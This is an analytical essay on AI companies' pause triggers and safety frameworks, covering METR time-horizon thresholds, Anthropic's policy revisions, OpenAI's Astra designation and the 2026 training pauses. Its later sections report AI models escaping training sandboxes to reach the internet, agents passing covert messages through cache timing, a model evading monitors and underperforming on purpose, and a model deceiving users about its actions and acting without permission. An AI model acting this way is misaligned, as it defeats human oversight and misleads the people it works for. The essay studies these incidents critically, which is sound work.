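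The score for any particular model is much less reliable. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66. METR counts a month as 167 working hours, so the two-month limit would be about 334 hours. Assuming, as the proposal does, that time horizons double every three and a half months, models would reach the limit around October 2026 if Opus 4.6's true time horizon was 66 hours, and around November 2027 if it was 5. For more than a year, a company could insist that it was still below the limit while its critics disagreed, and the measurements might not settle the matter. A rule would also have to specify working time, because two calendar months contain more than four times as many hours, which would delay the trigger by about another seven months.

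More long tasks would narrow the range, but they are expensive to make. By January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026). Testing a limit of two months properly would mean paying skilled people to spend two months on each attempt, so thirty tasks with one attempt each would take five years of work. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change time horizons by a factor of 2.3. With an error that large, a measured horizon of two months might actually be less than one month or more than four.

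It isn't clear what a two-month horizon would mean, either. A researcher who co-wrote the original study, writing for METR (2026), calls speculation about such long horizons "fraught". METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra wonders whether the concept starts to break down for tasks of several weeks. A company can split a large project among many AI agents, which it can't easily do with an hour of debugging. It might therefore automate much of its research while each agent's time horizon was still far below two months, in which case the trigger would come too late.

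*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI performs far worse on real work inside those companies than METR's figures suggest. If that is right, the trigger might instead stop a company too early, before its models could do much research by themselves.

Equal multiples of a time horizon don't represent equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The relationship between task length and difficulty was more regular outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, which is somewhat reassuring for a much higher limit. But two months is far longer than most of the tasks anyone has timed.

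A pause trigger would also change what companies stand to gain from the test. A high score now brings a company prestige, but if it meant a pause, the company would benefit from a low score. Failing a handful of long tasks might be enough to get one. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at almost 60 per cent of the tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR put its time horizon at 59 minutes because it failed every task of two to four hours. The post raises the concern that a few tasks have too much influence on a model's apparent ability. Evaluators would need to make sure that nobody had held the model back.

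They would also need access to unreleased models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers only public models and warns that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. Anthropic finished training three stronger internal models between July and October 2026, and a trigger that used only public scores would have missed all three.

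### Discretion or cautious defaults

Anthropic concluded from its difficulties with thresholds that it needed more flexibility. Someone could equally conclude that when a company can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, it should act as if the model has.

From October 2024, Anthropic required a positive case that its models were far enough from each threshold, so an inconclusive result counted against the model. That is why it applied stronger safeguards in May 2025. The current policy reverses this for automated research, where a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz relays the argument that if Anthropic doesn't trust itself to measure the abilities that might trigger a pause, this counts against voluntary self-governance.

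The worked example gives some support to a cautious default. With no test at all, always pausing leads to a loss of 5 units per model, compared with 10 for never pausing. But this holds only because the loss from each pause is small. If it were 15 units, always pausing would be worse. Karnofsky was worried about pauses that might last for years and might not make the world safer, and a cautious default that required such a pause whenever the evidence was unclear could easily do more harm than good.

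A company can avoid much of this problem by matching its response to the evidence. Suppose the danger would cause 100 units of harm, and a safeguard that costs 1 unit would prevent half of it. The safeguard is worth using if the chance of danger is above 2 per cent. Replacing it with a full pause would cost 4 more units and prevent the other half, which is worthwhile above 8 per cent. The company can therefore act without knowing the exact probability. If its estimates range from 3 to 30 per cent, it should use the safeguard straight away and look for better evidence on whether to pause.

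Anthropic's policy says it may make sense to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding requirements. METR's time horizon would work better as one of these thresholds than as the trigger for a complete halt. If a two-week horizon triggered an outside review, a large measurement error would only make the review start some months early or late. If the speed-up might plausibly have reached twofold, the company could be required to wait a short time before using a new model to build its successor, unless evaluators with full access found that the speed-up was smaller.

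Cautious defaults also give companies a reason to measure better. Under Anthropic's promises to delay, the company can continue when evidence is missing, so it has little to gain from resolving the doubt. If it had to wait until the doubt was resolved, it would have good reason to pay for tests on long tasks, careful surveys and outside access. It would also have a reason to produce evidence that made its models look safe, so someone else would have to judge whether the evidence was good enough.

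## Whether fixed triggers have held under pressure

Even a well-defined trigger binds a company only if the company keeps it in place as it gets close to building a dangerous model. Critics of discretionary clauses often assume that a firmer promise would have been binding, and two such promises have existed long enough to check this. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause scaling if its safeguards fell behind, but withdrew the promise before it had to pause for any model. OpenAI promised to halt development of any model that reached its Critical level, and in 2026 it decided that a model had reached that level.

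### Anthropic's pledge from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic was selling Claude 2 when it made its pledge, and a pause was still hypothetical.

In October 2024 Anthropic rewrote the rule. If a model turned out to need level 3 safeguards that weren't ready, the company would now "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance but were faster or simpler to set up. These could include blocking some of the model's answers, switching users to a weaker model on dangerous subjects, or moving the weights to an isolated network. If no temporary measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights, though it expected to do this rarely.

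Anthropic still committed to a training pause. It would not train another model as capable as the one that needed level 3 security until that security was in place. It would compare the new model with the earlier one during training and stop if the new one caught up. Temporary measures weren't enough to lift this pause, so it was still a binding trigger. The company also promised to rehearse pauses and warn staff about the possibility. But the pause now began only after Anthropic had decided that a model needed stronger security, whereas the 2023 tests were meant to give a warning well before that point.

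Anthropic's changelog describes the 2024 revision as more flexible while "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. The notable changes it lists do not concern pausing. A week after the revision, Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet under level 2 safeguards. Nothing public suggests the old wording would have stopped that release, so the timing is weak evidence of pressure.

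The timing in May 2025 is more suggestive. Version 2.2 of the policy took effect on 14 May, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected with level 3 safeguards. The revision changed a footnote about which thieves the level 3 security standard had to stop. The standard had explicitly excluded only one group of insiders, "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It now excluded every insider working for a state and every "sophisticated" insider, a category that covers anyone with lasting access to the systems that process model weights and anyone who can request temporary access.

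Anthropic therefore no longer had to show that it could prevent thefts by many of the employees best placed to commit them. It said that protection against these employees wasn't warranted because the danger behind the standard was that large numbers of people would gain unguarded access to a model that could help make weapons.

The dates, the new wording and this explanation are all on record. Critics infer that Anthropic couldn't meet the old standard and lowered it to release Opus 4 on time. Karnofsky's account partly supports them, because he thinks stopping such employees would have been unrealistic in the time available. But he also says staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered those employees, so the revision may have settled a real ambiguity. Even if so, Anthropic clarified its own condition eight days before releasing a model that had to satisfy it.

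Failing the security standard would have affected more than one release, because the surviving training pause would have stopped Anthropic from training any model as capable as Opus 4, including its successors.

### The removal in February 2026

By early 2026, the problem was the next safety level, level 4. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required at least level 4 security, meant to stop state-backed thieves, for a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic also expected to require level 4 safeguards for a model that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. It had promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training a model that reached it, but it published no further version of the policy until it dropped the system.

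On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two research thresholds. If it had, Anthropic would have needed level 3 security and a written case that the model's risks were acceptable, so it would not necessarily have had to pause. Only the higher threshold was likely to force a long pause.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the unconditional pledge, mainly because Anthropic had concluded that pausing alone might make the world less safe. Anthropic recommends safety standards for the whole industry but wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

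| Date | Pause clause | Anthropic's models at the time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause if safeguards fall behind scaling | Claude 2 on sale |
| October 2024 | Pause training of any model as capable as one that needs level 3 security, until that security is ready | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet released a week later |
| May 2025 | Same pause, with fewer insiders covered by the security standard | Claude Opus 4 released eight days later |
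| February 2026 | No unconditional pause; delays depend on competitors | Claude Opus 4.6 judged below the lower research threshold two weeks earlier |

Anthropic removed the pledge because it could see a pause coming that it thought would be a mistake. Its leaders thought models might reach the higher thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky wanted to act before a pause was due. Some critics infer that a particular unreleased model was about to trigger the pledge, but no public document shows this, and Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for a year. Critics usually predict that a company will break such a pledge after a model crosses the threshold, whereas Anthropic removed its pledge in advance.

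### The night Astra came close to OpenAI's threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, also from 2023, allowed the company to continue developing a model only if its risk was "high" or lower with safeguards in place, and to release it only if that risk was "medium" or lower. To measure this risk, OpenAI would run the same tests on the model with its safeguards switched on.

The document describes a hypothetical case close to what later happened. In it, OpenAI's staff forecast that a model will reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months. The company stops training the model and resumes only after an outside audit confirms that safeguards bring the risk down to "high". The document calls pausing a last resort, though a potentially necessary one.

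In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the levels with a judgment about whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which made the standard for release harder to check. But the company also made the cybersecurity threshold easier to reach. In 2023 a model could reach it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects", or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack. The 2025 version kept the second criterion but relaxed the first, so that finding and exploiting such flaws in many well-protected critical systems was enough.

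OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* described the two remaining thresholds, High and Critical, as mapping to "specific operational commitments". This wording makes it harder to read the halt at the Critical level as mere guidance, even though the halt appears in a column of guidelines.

In a real case, OpenAI had days of notice rather than six months. It tested Astra over a few days in early August 2026, decided on the night of the 6th that it couldn't rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities, and published this the next day. It then paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new security requirements and began monitoring every agentic use of the model, including in training.

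Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff would be unable to proceed for "as long as it takes" to bring training runs up to the requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. This rule was binding on each piece of work and set a condition for resuming it, although OpenAI had written that condition only that summer.

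The threshold doesn't explain all of the slowdown. OpenAI had already paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks after a security incident in July. Earlier in the week of the Astra finding, a member of its technical staff said at a conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported. OpenAI later gave both the incident and the finding as reasons for taking more time. It tied the strictest security requirements and the monitoring of all use of the model with tools specifically to Astra's possible Critical status.

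### Whether development halted

OpenAI never reported a complete halt. After the two-week pause, it continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, while many Astra tasks were on hold pending a more secure environment. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra, until 28 August.

In the 1 September post that designated Astra Critical, OpenAI also announced that its safeguards were good enough for release. The company released the model two days later, less than four weeks after its first warning. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

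The evidence that Astra had reached the threshold was strong. It had scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. In a newer test, it had found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. Experts also saw it break out of a well-protected browser and, separately, take full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

By OpenAI's account, it never lacked adequate safeguards for Astra after finding the model to be Critical. The framework requires a halt only if it did. OpenAI decides both whether a model is Critical and whether its safeguards are adequate, so it can avoid a halt by announcing the two findings together. There is no evidence that it delayed the Critical finding to do this, and it had been treating Astra as possibly Critical since 7 August. But if the clause had applied as soon as OpenAI couldn't rule out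 the Critical threshold, the company would have had to stop all development of Astra that day, unless it could show that it had already specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI decided that Astra needed safeguards against people using it for serious attacks and against the model itself taking harmful actions nobody had authorised. Such unauthorised actions could happen during training as well as after release.

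To guard against misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests, added stricter limits for accounts it considered risky, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. In tests that tried to trick it into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI admitted that the limits would also hinder some legitimate defensive work, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

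OpenAI relied on training and monitoring to guard against unauthorised actions. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into surrounding systems 56 per cent of the time when its assigned task was very hard, while Astra never did. During internal work, the company also encrypted saved copies of the model, isolated its training and testing, and required an alignment evaluation before staff could use it.

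These results show considerable improvement, but OpenAI's framework sets no Critical standard to compare them with. Under the 2023 wording, an outsider could at least have asked what level of risk Astra reached with its safeguards on.

One result also counts against the safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol because it has more control over what its written reasoning reveals. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because it was less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules. That decision may well have been reasonable, but a reader can't derive it from the framework.

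### Rewriting OpenAI's framework

In April 2025, a critic pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company hadn't worked out how it would respond to Critical models. In May 2026, about ten weeks before the Astra warning, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

On 18 August, while much of the Astra work was on hold, OpenAI announced that it would change its safety framework. It wanted the framework to cover monitoring, alignment and security throughout training as well as deployment, and to better reflect what future models could do. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that most of the existing text dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the systems OpenAI was building.

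OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and released it under the old text, and did not change the instruction to halt. The changes it described in August were stricter than that text. For the most capable models, OpenAI now wanted stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, whereas the framework had concentrated on dangerous abilities. This weakens the suspicion that a company invites when it rewrites its rules while applying them to a model.

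By November, OpenAI had also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It was using safety cases and training its frontier models without live internet access, in addition to its stage-by-stage reviews, but it had not yet added any of these practices to its framework. Until it publishes a new version, nobody outside the company can tell whether it will keep the halt at the Critical level or replace it with the reviews.

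### How often companies weaken their commitments

The histories of two clauses can't show how companies usually revise their frameworks. Zhu collected every public version of the twelve companies' frameworks, except three that could no longer be retrieved. Seven companies had published more than one version. The study covers 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions, including those that appear only in the later version.

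Zhu looked for each commitment from an older version in the newer one and recorded whether the company had kept it, strengthened it, weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strong the duty was, what the company would disclose or what the consequences would be. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's explanation of the revision would learn about the change.

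By the counts in Zhu's table, companies weakened, removed or relocated about 43 per cent of the 536 commitments in the older versions, left about 43 per cent unchanged and strengthened about 14 per cent. The share weakened, removed or relocated is 75 per cent when only material changes are counted, because that excludes the unchanged commitments. Companies also added 173 new commitments, a third of them in a single revision by Meta.

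When companies explained a revision, they did not identify 64 per cent of the material changes by Zhu's strict count, or 30 per cent by the lenient count, and they omitted weakenings more often than strengthenings. The counts differ because companies sometimes acknowledged a change without specifying it, as in "we made our safeguard requirements less prescriptive".

Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge in Version 3.0 was among the best-explained changes, but the company's explanation did not mention two other changes in the same revision. Version 3.0 also dropped a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards, and it moved commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document. The May 2025 change to the security standard was easier to find because Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing every edit.

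Zhu also found that companies often removed numbers from their thresholds. Anthropic's research threshold seems to be an example. Version 2.2 estimated that a model would cross the higher threshold if effective compute grew about a thousandfold in a year. The table of thresholds in version 3.0 refers only to two years of progress in one year. Zhu found nine cases in which companies replaced a document without giving it a new version number, and two of these involved material changes.

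### How far to trust the figures

A Claude model from Anthropic did the first round of coding. Zhu individually reviewed 244 of the 710 entries and checked a sample of 45 others, which led to one correction. The model then coded all the entries three more times, and Zhu re-examined the 249 where any new run disagreed with the existing codes. Fresh copies of the model recoded those 249 without seeing the earlier answers, and Zhu settled the remaining disagreements.

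The study had no second human coder, so it relies on agreement between versions of Claude. This is weaker evidence than agreement between people, because the models may make the same mistakes and all of them used Zhu's instructions. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is also one of the companies in the study, so comparisons between it and the others need extra care.

Two Claude models coded a sample of 50 entries. They agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material and which way it went. Their agreement with Zhu on whether a company had announced the change fully or only partly fell below a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. They agreed far more on whether the company had mentioned the change at all, so the 30 per cent figure depends less on the coder's judgment than the 64 per cent figure does. The two models classed 78 and 77 per cent of the sampled changes as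 weakening, compared with 85 per cent in Zhu's coding.

Some of Zhu's counting rules also affect the totals. If a company strengthened one part of a commitment and weakened another, Zhu counted the change as weakening. Without those mixed cases, the share of weakening changes falls from 75 to 70 per cent. If a whole section of a framework counts as one unit, the share of unidentified changes falls from 64 to 49 per cent.

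The study can't show that companies weakened pause clauses in particular, because it covers everything in the frameworks, including testing, security and disclosure. It also doesn't measure how close a company's models were to a threshold when the company changed its framework. Zhu has no comparable figures for other industries and does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything. The people who write the explanations may be more interested in what they added than in what they loosened.

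The results still make it unlikely that Anthropic's pledge was an isolated case. Whichever company is excluded, at least two-thirds of the remaining traced changes weaken, remove or relocate a commitment.

### Revising a promise and breaking it

Defenders of Anthropic can reply that changing a rule openly is different from breaking it. Anthropic promised to publish any new version of its framework before it took effect and to log the differences. Following such a procedure gives employees, customers and governments a chance to object, which they would not have if a company quietly ignored its own rule.

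Anthropic has also admitted to breaches. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days after the deadline in its policy, and said the delay had improved them. The breach was trivial, but it shows that violations of a firm rule are easy to recognize.

Revisions can also make a framework stricter. OpenAI's 2025 changes to its cybersecurity threshold probably made it easier for Astra to count as Critical. In its latest revision, Google DeepMind strengthened ten commitments and weakened six. A company that could never amend its framework would be stuck with its early mistakes.

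This is a good defence against the charge of dishonesty, but changing a rule openly doesn't make the old rule any more binding.

If Anthropic had been bound in May 2025 by a 90-day waiting period like that of the invented company Alder, the old security standard would have applied until August. Anthropic would have had to meet it, use temporary measures or delay Opus 4. In February 2026, the same rule would have kept the pledge in force until late May. That might not have led to a pause, but outsiders would have had three months to respond before the pledge ended.

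Version 3.0 includes a weaker protection of this kind for Anthropic's public safety goals. The company will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it can't achieve it. A similar rule for the old security standard would at least have made Anthropic explain whether it was correcting a mistake or weakening a requirement it couldn't meet.

### What the triggers achieved

The earlier triggers did lead to safeguards. Anthropic had its level 3 protections, including filters to block help with weapons, in place when it released Opus 4. The company expected the security standard alone to need roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees working on security or closely related jobs. Anthropic counts the policy's ability to force such work as a past success.

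OpenAI's thresholds had a similar effect. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology, the company announced stronger safeguards, more testing and additional security. It first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and strengthened its protections with each later release. The monitoring it extended that summer uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model use it covers. OpenAI wrote that its new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

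Neither company can show what it would have done without a trigger. Karnofsky, who was in a good position to know, thinks Anthropic's filters would have been less robust. But OpenAI's July incident would probably have led to much of the same security work even if Astra had stayed below the threshold.

In each of these cases, the company could build what it needed in weeks or months, so the triggers worked as deadlines. Anthropic didn't think it could meet its level 4 security standard without a pause that might last years, and it withdrew the requirement before the deadline came. Two companies are far too few to establish a pattern, but these cases fit the idea that a voluntary trigger holds while the company can comply without a long delay. OpenAI had safeguards it considered adequate within four weeks of its warning about Astra, but it has not yet had to apply its halt to a model whose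 safeguards would take a year.

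## Whether companies pause when they are free not to

OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August 2026 under a threshold it had written in advance. In the autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic both held work back in decisions they presented as voluntary. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and shelved a model it had planned to release in October. Anthropic put off training its next model until at least January. Critics of discretionary clauses expect companies to carry on when they are free to choose, so the autumn pauses are evidence against that view. The strength of that evidence depends on why the companies stopped and what they gave up.

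### OpenAI's 11 days

On 20 September, a research model that OpenAI was training gained access to the internet. OpenAI had meant it to work in an "offline world", a stored copy of web pages for browsing practice. The model exploited a mistake in OpenAI's settings for the domain name system, the internet's address book, and queried a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later.

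If this was a highest-priority alert, the run continued for roughly two hours past the 30-minute limit OpenAI had announced in August.

OpenAI then stopped far more than that one run. It paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI told the public on 25 September, and later said that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. By that account, the pause began on 20 September, five days before the public knew there was a problem. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, had reported that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed its agents' unexpected behaviour on federal websites, which made the pause look like a response to bad news.

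OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". During the pause, it tested its defences by having teams of agents running on its strongest cybersecurity models look for ways out of the research environment. The agents found many. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. Some agents also found a way to send each other messages by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load.

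OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before it resumed. According to ANI, OpenAI concluded that agents could not easily get online without its monitors noticing. That is a lower standard than finding that agents could not get online at all, and it relies on the monitors to catch any that do.

The results also cast doubt on OpenAI's earlier decision to resume. After its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI cut most of its models' connections to the internet but kept some for logging, metrics and authentication. It later found that red-teaming agents, which attack a system to test it, had discovered vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services", according to Business Standard. OpenAI evidently thought its defences were good enough by 28 August, the date it had scheduled for its largest training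 run, but a model got past them just over three weeks later.

The public did not learn that training had resumed until 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. For the 22 days before that, anyone relying on OpenAI's announcements would have thought the pause was still on. OpenAI has kept one restriction in place since the pause, training its frontier models without live internet access until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company didn't describe those improvements.

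### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September, while training was still on hold, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one that had reached the internet. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users what it had done.

According to The Wall Street Journal's interview with Jain, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on 3 September, and wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken. It would push ahead with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. One improvement was that it was less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and avoiding this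 kind of "laziness", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

OpenAI kept the underlying base model and planned to train it further with reinforcement learning. On 17 November, 50 days after announcing that it had shelved GPT-6.1, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the new model is Critical in cybersecurity and is OpenAI's first public model to reach High in self-improvement, and that OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters in response. So OpenAI had been waiting for a better-behaved model and was willing to release one with more dangerous capabilities.

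Outsiders never had access to GPT-6.1 Astra, so they can't easily test whether its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better behaved. They have to rely on OpenAI's own comparison.

### Anthropic's delay

Amodei's essay of 30 November described several measures, which some headlines treated as one. The six-week delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage of training, of a future model. Anthropic moved the start from November to January to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Smaller research projects continue, according to Mynavi News. WPXI reported that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that its purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He also said Anthropic would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

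Anthropic had separately stopped the general release of new frontier models because of a problem with its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" the company thought more capable models required. Anthropic will resume releases when the classifiers improve. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its controls.

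After Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it waits 14 days before letting researchers use the model to help improve later ones. This gives people time to study the new model first.

Anthropic is also moving staff to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that dozens of technical employees had already moved indefinitely, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, are following.

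### Clauses, decisions and outside checks

| | OpenAI's training pause | GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic's pretraining delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | A model reached the internet during training | Deception and acting without permission | Better security and alignment |
| Basis | An incident; no clause cited in its October statement | A safety "bar"; no clause cited in Jain's statement | Voluntary, according to Amodei |
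| Length | 11 days | 50 days until a newer model's release | At least six weeks |
| Condition for going ahead | OpenAI is confident it has additional safeguards | A model that meets OpenAI's bar | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress |
| When the public heard | Five days after it began | Before the planned release | On the last day of November |

OpenAI might have been able to cite its framework in both of its cases. The framework requires adequate safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and a model escaping onto the internet is good evidence that the safeguards on OpenAI's most capable models weren't adequate. OpenAI had also justified releasing GPT-6 Astra partly because it was less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules, and the company would have struggled to make the same argument for a successor that exceeded its authority more often. Some of what looks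 like free choice may therefore have been compliance with a loosely worded duty.

Anthropic's delay is a clearer example of discretion. Neither of the company's two promises to delay appears to have applied, which left only its statement that it "would strongly consider pausing". If Anthropic did consider pausing in November, it chose to do so when it could have continued without breaking the clause.

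The public statements don't make clear who made the final decision. Jain explained the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, which followed concerns that researchers had raised in testing. For future training runs, OpenAI's published guidelines on safety cases list its research lead, head of safety and chief scientist among those who approve a run. Mowshowitz would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power to object isn't concentrated at one level of management. Anthropic's policy assigns such decisions to its chief executive and responsible scaling officer, and Amodei announced this one himself.

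All of the resumption conditions are public, and all depend on the company's own judgment. OpenAI's was the easiest to satisfy as written, since it required only confidence in additional safeguards. OpenAI still did a good deal of specific work, and it has since made red-teaming with large amounts of computing power part of the safety cases that determine whether frontier training can proceed, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026). In September, however, critics could not have predicted when the pause would end or held OpenAI to a particular test.

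Outsiders could check very little of this. METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research came closest, with a pilot review at OpenAI that ended on 11 August, before the September pause. Each sent one researcher, and OpenAI accompanied both on site. The researchers found several flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information.

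OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes when they published their summary in October. The lack of verification matters because OpenAI's case for resuming after the September pause relied on its monitors to catch an escaping agent.

Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture work inside Anthropic and could presumably tell whether a large pretraining run had started. In his response to the essay, Mowshowitz thinks neither company gives evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly to protect its intellectual property. Even with full access in January, an evaluator would have trouble checking the most important claim, that the run would otherwise have begun in November. Large projects often start late for other reasons, and a company can describe such a delay as caution.

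### What the companies gave up

An eleven-day pause is short even in a close race. It would use up about an eighth of a three-month lead over the nearest rival. OpenAI also kept using its chips during that time, because the red-teaming took a vast amount of computing power.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also seems to have done OpenAI little commercial harm. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old and still on sale. OpenAI had planned its next release for October, and the replacement arrived two and a half to seven weeks late, depending on the planned day. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the replacement scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion when it launched the model, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior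 Release* (2026), so the episode hadn't obviously frightened investors.

Anthropic is giving up more. It has delayed some product launches as well as the training run, and it is transferring experienced people out of the teams that build its models. I expect the transfers to matter longer than the delay, because a company can start a training run the day a pause ends, but rebuilding a team takes longer. Transfers are also harder to fake than a changed start date.

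The 14-day wait is a smaller sacrifice. If the rule had applied to the three internal models Anthropic finished between July and October, researchers couldn't have used the newest model for capability research for 42 of about 120 days, but they could have used the one before it. Fourteen days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei wants the law to require, though Anthropic calls its rule a trial. The difference gives a rough idea of how long the company will wait when its rivals don't have to.

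Anthropic's shares opened about 7 per cent higher on the day of the essay and closed up 15.9 per cent, at $106.45. This counts against the theory that investors always push a company to keep going, but it also makes it harder to call the delay a sacrifice. Mowshowitz said a long, costly pause would prove him wrong, and six weeks with a rising share price probably doesn't qualify.

The price may have had little to do with the pause, though. The stock had been trading for only 11 days. In the same essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own wherever it could, and that Claude had sped this up. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day, so investors were also reading the essay for commercial news.

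### Why the companies stopped

OpenAI's training pause is the best evidence for people who trust the companies' judgement. By OpenAI's timeline, its staff found a danger, stopped work on the company's most capable models and started looking for other weaknesses before there was any public reaction to the escape. No outside body ordered the pause. Defenders of discretion want flexibility for unforeseen problems like this one, since a rule written in 2023 would have been very unlikely to mention a gap in the address system of a simulated internet.

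But OpenAI was already under heavy pressure. Its agents had hacked Hugging Face two months earlier, and another public breach would have been far worse than an 11-day delay. Lawmakers were calling for a slowdown, and Altman had just endorsed one. OpenAI therefore had good commercial reasons to stop a leak quickly, even if it cared only about its business.

The announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra came at an even more sensitive moment. According to AP (2026), Altman was due to address OpenAI's developer conference the next day, when the company's president was also due at the White House. On the Monday of the announcement, Florida's attorney general publicised a request for an emergency court order to stop ChatGPT's development until third parties had approved its guardrails. In the filing, the attorney general used Altman's support for a slowdown against him, arguing that OpenAI's leaders "have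 asked the government to tie them to the mast".

There was also political pressure against slowing down. President Trump had told reporters the week before that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". An announcement that pleased Florida officials could annoy the White House, so a company trying only to please politicians might not have made it.

Altman gave a more ordinary explanation on CNBC. He described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, because the model would not have been good for users. He is probably right, since customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work, and companies often cancel disappointing products. That makes the decision weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that customers loved.

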